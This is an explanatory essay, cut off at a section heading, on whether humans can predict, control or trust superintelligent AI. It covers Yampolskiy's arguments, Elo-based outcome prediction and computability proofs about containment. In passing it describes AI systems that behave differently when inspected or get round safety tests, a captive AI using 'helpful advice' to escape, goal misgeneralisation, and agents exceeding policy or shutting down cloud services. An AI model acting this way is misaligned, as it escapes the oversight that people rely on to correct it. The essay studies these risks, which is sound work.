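# Can Humans Predict, Control or Trust Machines Far Smarter Than Themselves?

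## What does it mean to predict, model, control or trust a machine?

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) defines the AI control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Most discussion of the problem concerns superintelligence, meaning a system that would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Some writers, including Yampolskiy, think the problem has no full solution. One argument for this view is that people cannot foresee what a much smarter machine will do, and they cannot control or sensibly trust what they cannot foresee.

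1. An overseer cannot predict an agent far more capable than itself.
2. To control a thing, one must predict it.
3. To predict a thing, one must have a model of it.
4. One has good grounds to trust only what one can predict or control.
5. So nobody can control such an agent, and nobody has good grounds to trust it.

An overseer is the person, group or weaker system responsible for directing or checking a machine, as a driving instructor does with a learner. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a taxi driver or a chess program. The capability gap is how far the agent exceeds its overseer at a given task. Most people live with such gaps. For example, someone who hires an accountant usually could not do the accounts as well herself, though she may be better at other tasks, such as cooking.

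The five-step form is a reconstruction whose parts come from different authors. A shorter version appears among the opinions Yampolskiy collects in the 2020 paper. Its writer holds that people could never be sure of a superintelligence's attitude towards them: "We would not understand them, because by definition, they are smarter than us." The writer concludes directly from this that people could not control superintelligences. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to supply the missing steps between not understanding and not controlling.

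Premise 3 matters less to the argument than it seems to, since the conclusion follows from the other three premises. It does support premise 1, because an overseer who cannot hold a model of the agent could not predict it either. It is also part of the equivalence argument, a stronger claim that prediction, modelling and control each require the others. An overseer who loses one would therefore lose all three, along with the grounds for trust.

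### Where the idea comes from

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce things its makers did not put into it. His evidence was a type of checkers program that learned from the record of its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand the elements of such a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task.

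Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" (recounted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment). Three decades after Wiener, Vinge argued more generally in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once greater-than-human intelligence arrives, people must discard their existing models of the world. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

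In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected half of Vinge's thesis. He described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes that line but emphasizes the unpredictability of actions. He offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its goals. His 2020 paper extended his pessimism to control.

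### Actions, outcomes and models

Yudkowsky's remark distinguishes two meanings of "predict". Action prediction is saying in advance which step an agent will take. Outcome prediction is saying what result the agent will bring about, without knowing the steps. A passenger in a strange city cannot tell which way the taxi will turn at the next lights but can still be fairly sure of reaching the station.

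The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not intuit its moves, or they would have played as well as it did, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions. The Arbital entry calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which someone is less confident about a smarter agent's next action and more confident about where its actions will lead.

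A thought experiment in the same entry shows that knowledge of outcomes does not reduce to knowledge of actions. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, its opponent assigns a probability to every legal move. If she has no idea which move it will make, she can give each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance and still be well calibrated. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the same probabilities she assigned to Deep Blue's. She has the same expectations about each machine's next move, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She would also think that an odd move from Deep Blue probably means its search found something good, while an odd move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Her probabilities don't capture her knowledge that Deep Blue selects moves for their tendency to win. Her beliefs about the outcome are separate from her beliefs about the moves only because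 she lacks the computing power to work out every line of play.

This comfort may not extend far beyond chess. In chess, the programmers specified the goal, and only what happens on the board matters. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, most of them with bad side effects, and that outside games people often know the goal only vaguely ("make the world better"). The taxi passenger wants to reach the station, but also cares about the safety of cyclists on the way. A forecast that an agent will reach its goal covers one feature of the outcome and may leave out the features that matter most to the overseer.

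Premise 1 also has limits in simple, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play and no intelligence can outplay them with a surprising move. Yampolskiy claims to prove only that people cannot predict a smarter AI's every step exactly, and he grants that they can still make better-than-random statistical forecasts about it.

A model is a representation of a system from which someone can derive something about its behaviour. A bus timetable is a model of a bus service. It leaves out the engines and the drivers and is wrong in heavy snow, but passengers still plan their mornings by it. Deep Blue's programmers had a coarse model of their program. They knew that it searches through possible continuations and picks the move it scores highest. From this they could derive that it would play to win, but not which moves it would make. Premise 3 is therefore easy to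 satisfy if any model counts. It is harder to determine whether an overseer can have a model that covers the outcomes the overseer cares about.

### Stopping, directing and being in control

For this argument, controlling a system means being able to keep its effects within a chosen set of outcomes. A dog owner can use a lead to keep a dog out of the road without knowing which lamp post it will sniff next. Premise 2 therefore looks doubtful if "predict" means action prediction, but much more plausible if it means outcome prediction, since the owner must foresee that a dog on a two-metre lead will not reach the traffic.

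Stopping a machine is also different from directing it. Directing it requires the ability to repeatedly bring about one result rather than another, while stopping it requires a working switch and the knowledge of when to use it. Wiener compared lacking that knowledge to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand, because his body sends him no information about its position. With a machine faster than its operators, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could have halted production at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have done so six months earlier. So even stopping a machine takes some prediction, at least the crude prediction that things will go badly if it continues.

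Yampolskiy divides control into four levels and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, the software infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because its software calculates that a workout would be good for the passenger.

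As the grades go up, the car does more of the modelling and the passenger does less. Under explicit control, the passenger needs to know what the car does when told to stop. Under aligned control, the result depends on how well the car's software models the passenger, who may have wanted to stop to photograph a bridge. Yampolskiy sees a trade-off between safety and control. In his view, literal obedience is dangerous because people give bad orders, full delegation leaves the machine in charge, and the two middle grades guarantee neither safety nor control. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a plainer retelling of the paper, he writes that "humanity can either be protected or respected, but not both".

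The scale ranks how freely the car interprets an order and whether it waits for one, but it leaves out whether the passenger can overrule the car. Passengers still have most of what people ordinarily mean by control if the car heads for the rest stop but obeys when told "no, here on the shoulder", or if it drives to the gym unasked but turns round when told to.

A broader account comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who complain that writers on losing control of AI rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably to achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, and nobody who wins an honest lottery was in control of winning. On their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

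- the ability to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop mattering;
- a control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides, intervenes and then senses again;
- requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to answer whatever disturbances the surroundings produce;
- sub-goals, among the people and parts doing the work, that fit the overall goal.

A thermostat that read the temperature once a year would have a loop and would still fail to keep a room warm.

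One consequence for the argument is that control can require fairly little prediction of individual actions. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that gets its parcels delivered by setting routes, constraints and bonuses, without steering its drivers at every moment. The company's managers, however, understand driving about as well as the drivers do, so the example cannot show that this method works across a wide capability gap. Another consequence is that control over a machine is distinct from control over one's own affairs. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some of its ability to reach its goals, even though no AI has gained control of anything. Premise 2 concerns control over the machine, although most people fear losing control over their own affairs.

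Control also belongs to someone in particular. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival meanings of controlling technology, describes Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop. Intruders have compromised it, and it records her through its camera and microphone without her knowledge. The laptop is under control in the engineer's sense, but Jessica is not the one controlling it.

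### Trust, delegation and checking

Trust means relying on a system without checking each thing it does, as people do with lifts. Delegation is handing a decision to another agent and accepting what it decides, as a patient under anaesthetic does with a surgeon. Verification is checking that a piece of work, or a system, has a stated property. People can sometimes verify work they couldn't do themselves, as when a customer who can't cut a key tests it in the lock.

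These ordinary cases cast doubt on premise 4. Someone who steps into a lift does not know how its controller schedules the stops, but she expects it to take her safely to the sixth floor because lifts are inspected and have a long record of not falling. If premise 4 refers to predicting actions, such cases refute it. If predicting outcomes is enough, the premise is close to a truism, because grounds for relying on a thing are roughly grounds for expecting an acceptable result. But then premise 1 must also deny that we can predict outcomes, which Yampolskiy's 2019 proof does not try to show. The argument works only if a wide enough capability gap prevents us from predicting results as well as steps. It might, because a capable agent with goals of its own could behave differently when inspected, unlike a lift.

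### How much smarter, and in what way

"Vastly smarter" can mean several things, which challenge different premises. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, which is better in kind. To show what speed alone could do, he asked readers to imagine being held captive by masters who think a million times more slowly. For each day the masters experienced, the captive would have some 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set him free. An overseer with enough time could still follow each of the captive's thoughts, so speed makes premise 1 true in practice but leaves it open in principle. Slowing the machine down would help with weak superhumanity but not with strong superhumanity. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

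When a machine surpasses its overseer in depth of search, as Deep Blue did, the overseer knows the rules and the goal but cannot match the calculation. The overseer therefore cannot predict the machine's actions but can still largely predict the outcome. Greater breadth of knowledge is more threatening, because an agent that knows many fields can use facts its overseer lacks and find strategies the overseer would not have recognised in advance as workable. The overseer then cannot list the possible side effects, which makes outcomes harder to predict too. A large number of copies creates a different problem. Ten thousand clerks no brighter than their manager still produce more than the manager can read, so control could fail through sheer volume even if Premise 1 were false of every one of them.

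Machines have surpassed people one task at a time. When Wiener wrote, checkers programs could beat their programmers, while chess programs played like fair amateurs. Yampolskiy lists later systems that were superhuman, including Deep Blue at chess, IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaZero at Go. Their developers could predict each system's aim but not its individual decisions. Systems in commercial use also make mistakes that a careful clerk would avoid. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy, and AI agents that inadvertently shut down Amazon's cloud services while working on the code. They conclude that people can lose some control to AI that is far from superintelligent. Yampolskiy notes that even a system less competent overall than its overseers can surprise them if it searches among options that they handle badly.

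## Can a less capable mind predict a more capable one?

Yampolskiy published a short proof of premise 1 in 2019 and repeated it in his 2020 paper. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

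The reasoning is sound for chess, and it explains why Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. It is weaker when applied to intelligence in general, or when readers take the proof to rule out more than perfect prediction.

### How far the proof reaches

Someone who could predict every move of a chess program would be as good as the program at chess, but might not be good at anything else. To be as smart as a superintelligence, she would have to predict its decisions in every field. The proof rules out a person who can do that, but people may still be able to predict everything the machine does in some fields. For example, a child with a pencil can work out in advance that a superintelligence trying to multiply 17 by 23 correctly will answer 391. Greater intelligence makes an agent harder to predict only where it leads to a different choice.

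This kind of predictability lasts only as long as the machine stays within the task. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a far-fetched example in which a machine playing tic-tac-toe turns some of its transistors into a radio, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. A machine that could do this would have more options than the nine squares, because every game takes place in a world much more complicated than the game.

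The proof also rules out only exact prediction, as Yampolskiy accepts. Someone could predict nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves and still not play as well as it does, because the move she gets wrong might lose her the game.

Another weak point is the inference that if she can predict the decision, she is as smart as the superintelligence. This holds if she does the predicting in her head. But anyone can download Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, for free and predict another copy's move by running it on the same position with the same settings. People who cheat at online chess do something very similar, and it does not make them any smarter. Yampolskiy could reply that the cheat and her copy together are as good at chess as Stockfish. That is true, but it produces no contradiction, because a superintelligence is defined as smarter than any person, which does not require it to be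 smarter than a person using a second superintelligence.

It is less clear that a copy would help an overseer. Running a copy of Stockfish is harmless because it can only print moves, but running a copy of a more general agent might be as dangerous as running the original. In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar worry about any predictor as complex as the agent it is meant to predict. If the predictor is itself generally intelligent, someone has to predict its behavior too.

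Access to the code is a smaller advantage. Results in computability theory rule out a prediction method that works for every program, but *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a particular one. Extra time also helps, since a player with a week to study a position may well foresee what a program will choose in a hundredth of a second.

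Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that access to a machine's strategy can outweigh the machine's greater intelligence in at least one game. He imagines a human who can read and copy the machine's strategy at any point and always picks the best reply to it, while the machine cannot copy her brain. He calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms her in some game, never does worse than her in any game, and never plays below the human average. His counterexample is a long version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The pot grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops takes the larger share. A player who reasons backwards from the last turn stops immediately. People in experiments overwhelmingly continue at first, and they earn more. A machine that stops immediately is therefore not superhuman, because it does worse than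 the average person. A machine that continues isn't superhuman either, because the human who has read its strategy beats it by stopping one turn before it would.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Ismail assumes that the human can compute the best reply to whatever she reads, which would be very hard if she were reading a large neural network. He also assumes that the machine can't model her, although a far more capable agent would probably be good at modelling people. And a machine that loses at centipede could still be better than everyone at everything else. But the theorem does show that the human can win by knowing her opponent's strategy, without being more skilled than the machine. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't separate that knowledge from skill.

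Prediction can also be easier than discovery, just as recognising the answer to a crossword clue is easier than finding it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested something like this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched the internal workings of the chess program AlphaZero for the ideas behind its plans, kept those that were absent from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples, and turned them into chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack by capturing with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's choices, and afterwards found more of its moves than before.

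So people can get better at predicting a stronger player without becoming as strong. We can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn to predict, because Schut and colleagues selected teachable ideas, and their four pupils were among the best chess players alive.

A weaker version of Yampolskiy's claim survives all this and seems hard to dispute. If an agent is better than its overseer at some task, and she has no special access to the agent and no extra time, she will mispredict some of its decisions, and some of those mistakes will matter. If none of them mattered, she could do as well as the agent by following her own predictions. The decisions she fails to predict will therefore include the ones that make the agent better than she is.

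Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish how often the less capable observer will be surprised. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and offers the rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. That rule goes well beyond his proof, and a large difference in ability doesn't always produce surprise. For example, even weak chess players aren't surprised when a grandmaster recaptures a queen.

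### The argument from world models

Yampolskiy's proof doesn't explain why prediction fails, or how the difficulty grows as an agent improves. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay posted online, tries to explain both. It describes agents in terms of reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns from rewards. Each agent has a model of its surroundings, which forecasts what each action would lead to, and a value function, which scores situations by the reward to expect from them. Together these determine the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation.

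The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to act adaptively, in many contexts, towards plausible goals. In a complex environment this takes a good model, so more intelligent agents have better models.
2. To predict what agent A will do, agent B has to capture A's current state, its model and its value function.
3. If B is less intelligent than A, B has a worse model of the world.
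4. B's worse model would then have to reproduce A's better one, which is a contradiction.

According to the paper, prediction should also get steadily harder as A becomes more intelligent, because every improvement in A's model gives B more to capture.

They consider the objection that B might make up for its worse model by being faster, or by finding a simpler way to compute what A computes. They reply that complex environments favor speed and efficiency, and that A, as the more intelligent agent, has probably had more exposure to these pressures. A's computation should therefore have less waste for B to exploit. They add that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

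On speed, the reply is convincing for a person who has to keep up with a machine in real time. It is less convincing if she can pause the machine, or if the overseer is another machine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks to imitate the chess engine Stockfish without searching through possible continuations. In tests on a smaller dataset, their 9-million-parameter network picked Stockfish's best move in about 63% of positions. A network of this size took around 15 milliseconds per position, while the version of Stockfish it imitated took about a second and a half. Even after much more training, such a network was far weaker than Stockfish. So a weaker and much faster system predicted most of a stronger one's choices, which the essay describes as implausible in practice. However, it had learned from more than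 a billion of Stockfish's evaluations, and an overseer facing a new agent in a new situation will have no such record.

The reply on simplicity seems to miss the more important objection, which is that A needs an accurate model of the world, while B needs an accurate model only of the parts of A that affect the question at hand. A cat has a much poorer model of the world than its owner does. It can still predict dinner from the sound of a tin, though it is much worse at predicting visits to the vet. If A's model is as compact as it can be, B cannot reproduce all of it with something smaller, so B cannot predict A exactly. But B can use an approximation that leaves things out, and the essay itself allows that good approximations of an agent's value function may be possible.

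The claim that prediction gets steadily harder also has exceptions. A learner driver's braking is less predictable than an expert's, and a beginner at tic-tac-toe is less predictable than a perfect player, at least when the perfect player has only one good move. When a problem has one best answer and the observer knows it, an agent becomes easier to predict as it improves. The essay's claim is more plausible for problems where the observer doesn't know the best answer, which are presumably the ones people would want a superintelligence to solve.

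### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

A less capable mind may be able to predict the result of a more capable mind's moves without being able to predict the moves themselves. This is called Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, expected it to win without knowing how. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with a recent version of Stockfish. An ordinary player cannot predict the moves Stockfish will make against her, but she can easily predict who will win.

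This can seem paradoxical, since a game's moves determine its result. That page's explanation is that the rules of chess fix an enormous structure of possible games, most of which no player, including Stockfish, can see. A stronger player knows more truths about this structure. A weaker player can be confident of the result because she knows that Stockfish knows more, even though she can't say what it knows.

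Chess players have a formula for this kind of confidence. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the difference between two ratings yields an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Every 400 points of rating gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101, or about 1%. Over a hundred games she can expect about one point, perhaps from two draws.

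| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

The formula contains no information about moves, and its forecasts are closest to certain when the players are badly mismatched. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list of chess programs with Stockfish at 3652 and its rival Leela Chess Zero at 3444. The 208-point gap gives Leela an expected score of about 23%, so the result of a single game between them is fairly uncertain. The result of a club player's game against either program would be much easier to predict.

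Ratings only have meaning among players who face the same opponents, so subtracting a human's rating from 3652 would be a mistake. For example, the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2299 on the chess site Lichess when it played mostly against other programs, and 2895 when it played only humans.

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained several networks on Stockfish's choices, recorded how often each one picked the same move as Stockfish, and had them play each other and Stockfish. Their best network matched Stockfish in 49% of test positions. It was rated 1995 and Stockfish 2689, which gives the network an expected score of just under 2% by the Elo formula. A system can evidently predict about half of a stronger player's moves and still lose almost every game. Among the five networks trained on the larger dataset, those that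 matched more of Stockfish's moves also had higher ratings, from the weakest, which matched 29% and was rated 1078, up to the best. Yampolskiy's link between predicting an agent and equalling it therefore seems to exist in chess, as a matter of degree.

Chess makes the overseer's task look easier in one respect, because she can list the legal moves. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee all the strategies open to it. Deep Blue was only mildly uncontainable, since it had to make legal moves and a good player could often work out afterwards why a move was strong.

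Arbital calls the harder case, in which the agent relies on facts its overseer doesn't know, strong uncontainability. Its example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century. This person might understand cooling a house with river water, but he would not see that the sketch is a solution, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. It is easier to recognize a solution than to discover one, which helped the grandmasters with AlphaZero but would not help him. If he trusted the engineer, he could still predict that the house would get cooler, but not that the machine might leak refrigerant.

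### Does predicting the result require knowing the goal?

The forecast that Stockfish will win assumes that it is playing to win. This assumption doesn't appear in the Elo formula because the ratings come from games in which the program was trying to win. If someone altered Stockfish to pick the worst move instead of the best, it would judge positions as well as before but lose games that its rating predicts it would win. *If Anyone Builds It* claims that smarter AIs are more predictable in one way, because it is easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward", but this helps only someone who knows the destination.

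Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum press this objection. They agree that nobody needs to predict every output of an AI system, which would defeat the purpose of having one. But people do need to know whether its behaviour will tend to bring about results in some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. A common answer is that knowing the system's utility function, meaning what it is trying to achieve, is enough, just as it is enough to know that AlphaGo is trying to win at Go. They reply that "utility function" can mean three things, and that in each case the answer either assumes what it is supposed to show or relies on imaginary technology.

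**A summary of behaviour.** On this reading, a system's utility function just describes the states it tends to bring about. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Whether an AI wants to hurt people then depends on whether it tends to hurt people, which is what the overseer was trying to find out.

Suppose that engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It becomes good at this, and they conclude that it values finding the square. Once outside, with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it had learned in training to prefer red ground. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the engineers would already have needed to predict what the robot would do to discover this preference in advance.

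They grant that knowing a utility function built in by engineers would solve the prediction problem, but they call hard-wired utility functions of the required kind a "technological fantasy". The most promising AI systems learn by minimising an error measure over their inputs and outputs, and have no separate goal written by an engineer.

The charge that the behavioural reading is circular seems too strong. People who expect the next rabbit to eat a carrot are generalising from rabbits they have already watched. That is ordinary induction, and it is circular only if the behaviour used as evidence is the same behaviour they want to predict. The real risk is that the new situation differs from the old ones in some way that matters, or that the agent behaves well because someone is watching.

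Engineers can test learned goals in a similar way. They could give the robot a pot of red paint in a walled yard before letting it out. They would need to have thought of paint, but not to know in advance what the robot would do with it. Ruoss and colleagues met a small, real case of this with a chess player they built, which always picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. In overwhelmingly strong positions several moves tied for the top score, so it sometimes drifted between winning plans without finishing any of them, and could end up with a draw or even a loss. Maximising its estimated chance of winning was not a reliable way to win from those positions. The researchers noticed the problem in its games and had Stockfish choose the move in such positions. So the worry about learned goals is justified, but people can find and correct the mistakes by watching what the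 machine does, provided that the mistakes are visible and do tolerable harm. The essay on world models questions whether such tests can be relied on with more advanced systems, which may be smart enough to get round them.

Chess programs already have built-in goals. Programmers wrote the search procedure that makes Stockfish look for good positions, and the rules of chess define checkmate. But recent versions also use a neural network to judge positions, so they mix what programmers specified with what the program learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are discussing candidates for general intelligence, and there their complaint looks right, because nobody has written a full goal for such a system in code.

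Much of the remaining disagreement is over how sure an overseer has to be. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue from the idea that no agent can foresee the result of its own deliberation, but they use this argument only against predictions made with certainty. They concede that people often make confident and reasonable forecasts about themselves, such as that they won't have ice cream for dinner. But with human survival at stake, they want predictions whose errors provably stay within a fixed margin. Testing a robot in a yard can't provide that guarantee, though it can provide the kind of evidence on which people accept most machines. Someone who finds such evidence sufficient for a chess program may reasonably want more for a superintelligence.

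Some forecasts require no knowledge of the agent's goal, and Yampolskiy's 2019 paper collects several. The writer Michael Nielsen suggests ruling out futures that would break the laws of physics. Similarly, chemists can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Arbital's contributors imagine finding a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. People could infer that it moved energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for, because efficient energy transport is useful for almost any goal.

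These forecasts would not reassure many overseers. Physical limits rule out almost none of the outcomes people fear. The forecasts based on what is useful for any goal mostly predict that the agent will acquire energy, matter and territory, which people may want for themselves. Bostrom also suggests a more hopeful method, which is to predict what a superintelligence will make of the world from its creators' values. But this assumes that the creators can give it their values, which the robot's engineers failed to do.

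A rough idea of an agent's goal may also become less useful as the agent becomes more capable. The essay on world models cites a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about an agent that pursues a fixed proxy for what people want, which omits some of the things they care about. Under plausible assumptions, an agent that optimizes the proxy far enough leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. A more capable agent can optimize further, so its overseer needs a more accurate idea of its goal to make an equally safe forecast. For example, a robot with the mistaken goal of making the ground red will ruin a floor if it has one tin of paint, but could ruin a whole town if it can also run a paint factory.

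## What do the theorems about computation prove?

Watching a robot in a walled yard gives an overseer evidence of what it will do elsewhere, but not proof. Several writers argue that nobody could have proof about a sufficiently advanced machine. They rely on theorems, most of them decades old, about what one computer program can determine about another. Nobody seriously disputes the older theorems, but people disagree about whether they matter to someone judging one particular machine.

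### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, but one that counts up until it reaches the largest whole number runs forever, because there is no such number. The halting problem is to determine whether a program will stop, given its text and input. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

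To prove this, suppose someone had such a procedure, D, which always finishes and always answers correctly. A programmer could use D to write another program, G. Given the text of any program, G uses D to find out whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If D answers "halts", G loops forever. If D answers "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D answers about it, so D is wrong about G, and no such D can exist.

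If a program halts, anyone can confirm this by running it until it stops. But no single procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop.

In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to nearly everything people might want to know about what a program does. His theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some of these functions have a property, such as giving 0 for every input, and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

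The proof relies on the halting problem. Suppose that some program Q has the property and that a program which never outputs anything lacks it. For any program M and input x, someone can write a new program that runs M on x, ignores the result, and then behaves like Q. The new program has the property if M halts on x and lacks it otherwise. A procedure that could detect the property in every program would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by counting.

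### A program that is safe only if another never stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same construction to argue about harm. They imagine a perfect containment system with two parts. The first, Harm(R, D), decides whether running program R on input D would harm people, where D could be as complex as the state of the world. The second blocks R if the answer is yes and lets it run otherwise. They then describe a program with two steps:

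1. Run program M on input x.
2. Harm humans.

Step 1 affects nothing outside the computer, and the program reaches step 2 only if step 1 finishes. The program is therefore harmful if M halts on x and safe otherwise. If a Harm procedure worked for every program, applying it to this one would show whether M halts on x. No procedure can determine that for every M and x, so no procedure can correctly classify every program as harmful or safe.

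Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem.

The proof is correct, but the capability gap plays no part in it, and the two-step program isn't clever. A superintelligent computer overseeing programs written by schoolchildren still couldn't have a procedure that judged every possible program correctly. So the theorem doesn't support the idea that prediction fails because the agent is smarter than the overseer.

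It also doesn't show that any particular program is beyond judgment. Every procedure fails on some program, but a different procedure may judge that program correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the example of the busy beaver, a simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, mathematicians knew them only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. People can keep solving such cases, but the methods they need become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

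The paper's claims are more modest than its title. In an early preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. The abstract of the 2021 version says this only of "total containment". In that version, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily low, but never zero. They point out that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and are right not to worry. But they doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence, and they admit that computability theory can't settle the matter.

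Rice's theorem rules out only a single test that works for every system. The forum post *Why humans won’t control superhuman AIs* overstates this result when it concludes that there is "no absolute way to test or certify an AI system" as safe.

Even the use of Rice's theorem is disputed. Alfonseca and colleagues take it to imply that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) develops a separate formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and rejects their general use of the theorem. At least one reason for caution is that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on the function a program computes. If two programs compute the same function but one takes a second and the other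 a century, only the fast one would seem intelligent.

### Why calculators still work

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are pessimists about AI safety, but they think this argument proves too much. Someone could write a program that behaves like a calculator only if M halts on x, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is a working calculator. Shops sell reliable calculators anyway, because a manufacturer has to check only its own design and can choose one that is easy to check. An AI developer can also choose what to build, and the theorem doesn't apply to a class of systems whose harmful behaviour never depends on the result of running arbitrary programs.

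They offer two replies on the pessimists' behalf. One is that whoever wants to run a powerful AI must show that it is safe, so it isn't enough that a proof might exist. The other is that calculators are a special case, because a highly intelligent system could probably run any program, at least if it can store intermediate results in its surroundings. They cite a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans that language models with an external memory can do this. Highly intelligent systems would then be unpredictable by default, and engineers would need a method of building predictable ones. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly grant that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt that a machine built to help with epidemics or climate change could work under such restrictions.

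The point about the burden of proof seems right. The point about universal machines is weaker than it looks, because a machine that can run every program can't necessarily do everything. A laptop with no network hardware can run any program that fits in its memory, but because it lacks that hardware, its owner can be sure it won't send an email even if she doesn't know what it is calculating.

This kind of certificate is harder to produce when the machine's output is advice. The two-step program contains a single labelled instruction for harming humans, so an engineer could find it and delete it. Advice has no such label, and whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. That dependence seems a much bigger obstacle to certifying a superintelligence than the halting problem, and it would remain even if every program were sure to stop.

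### What a gatekeeper can check

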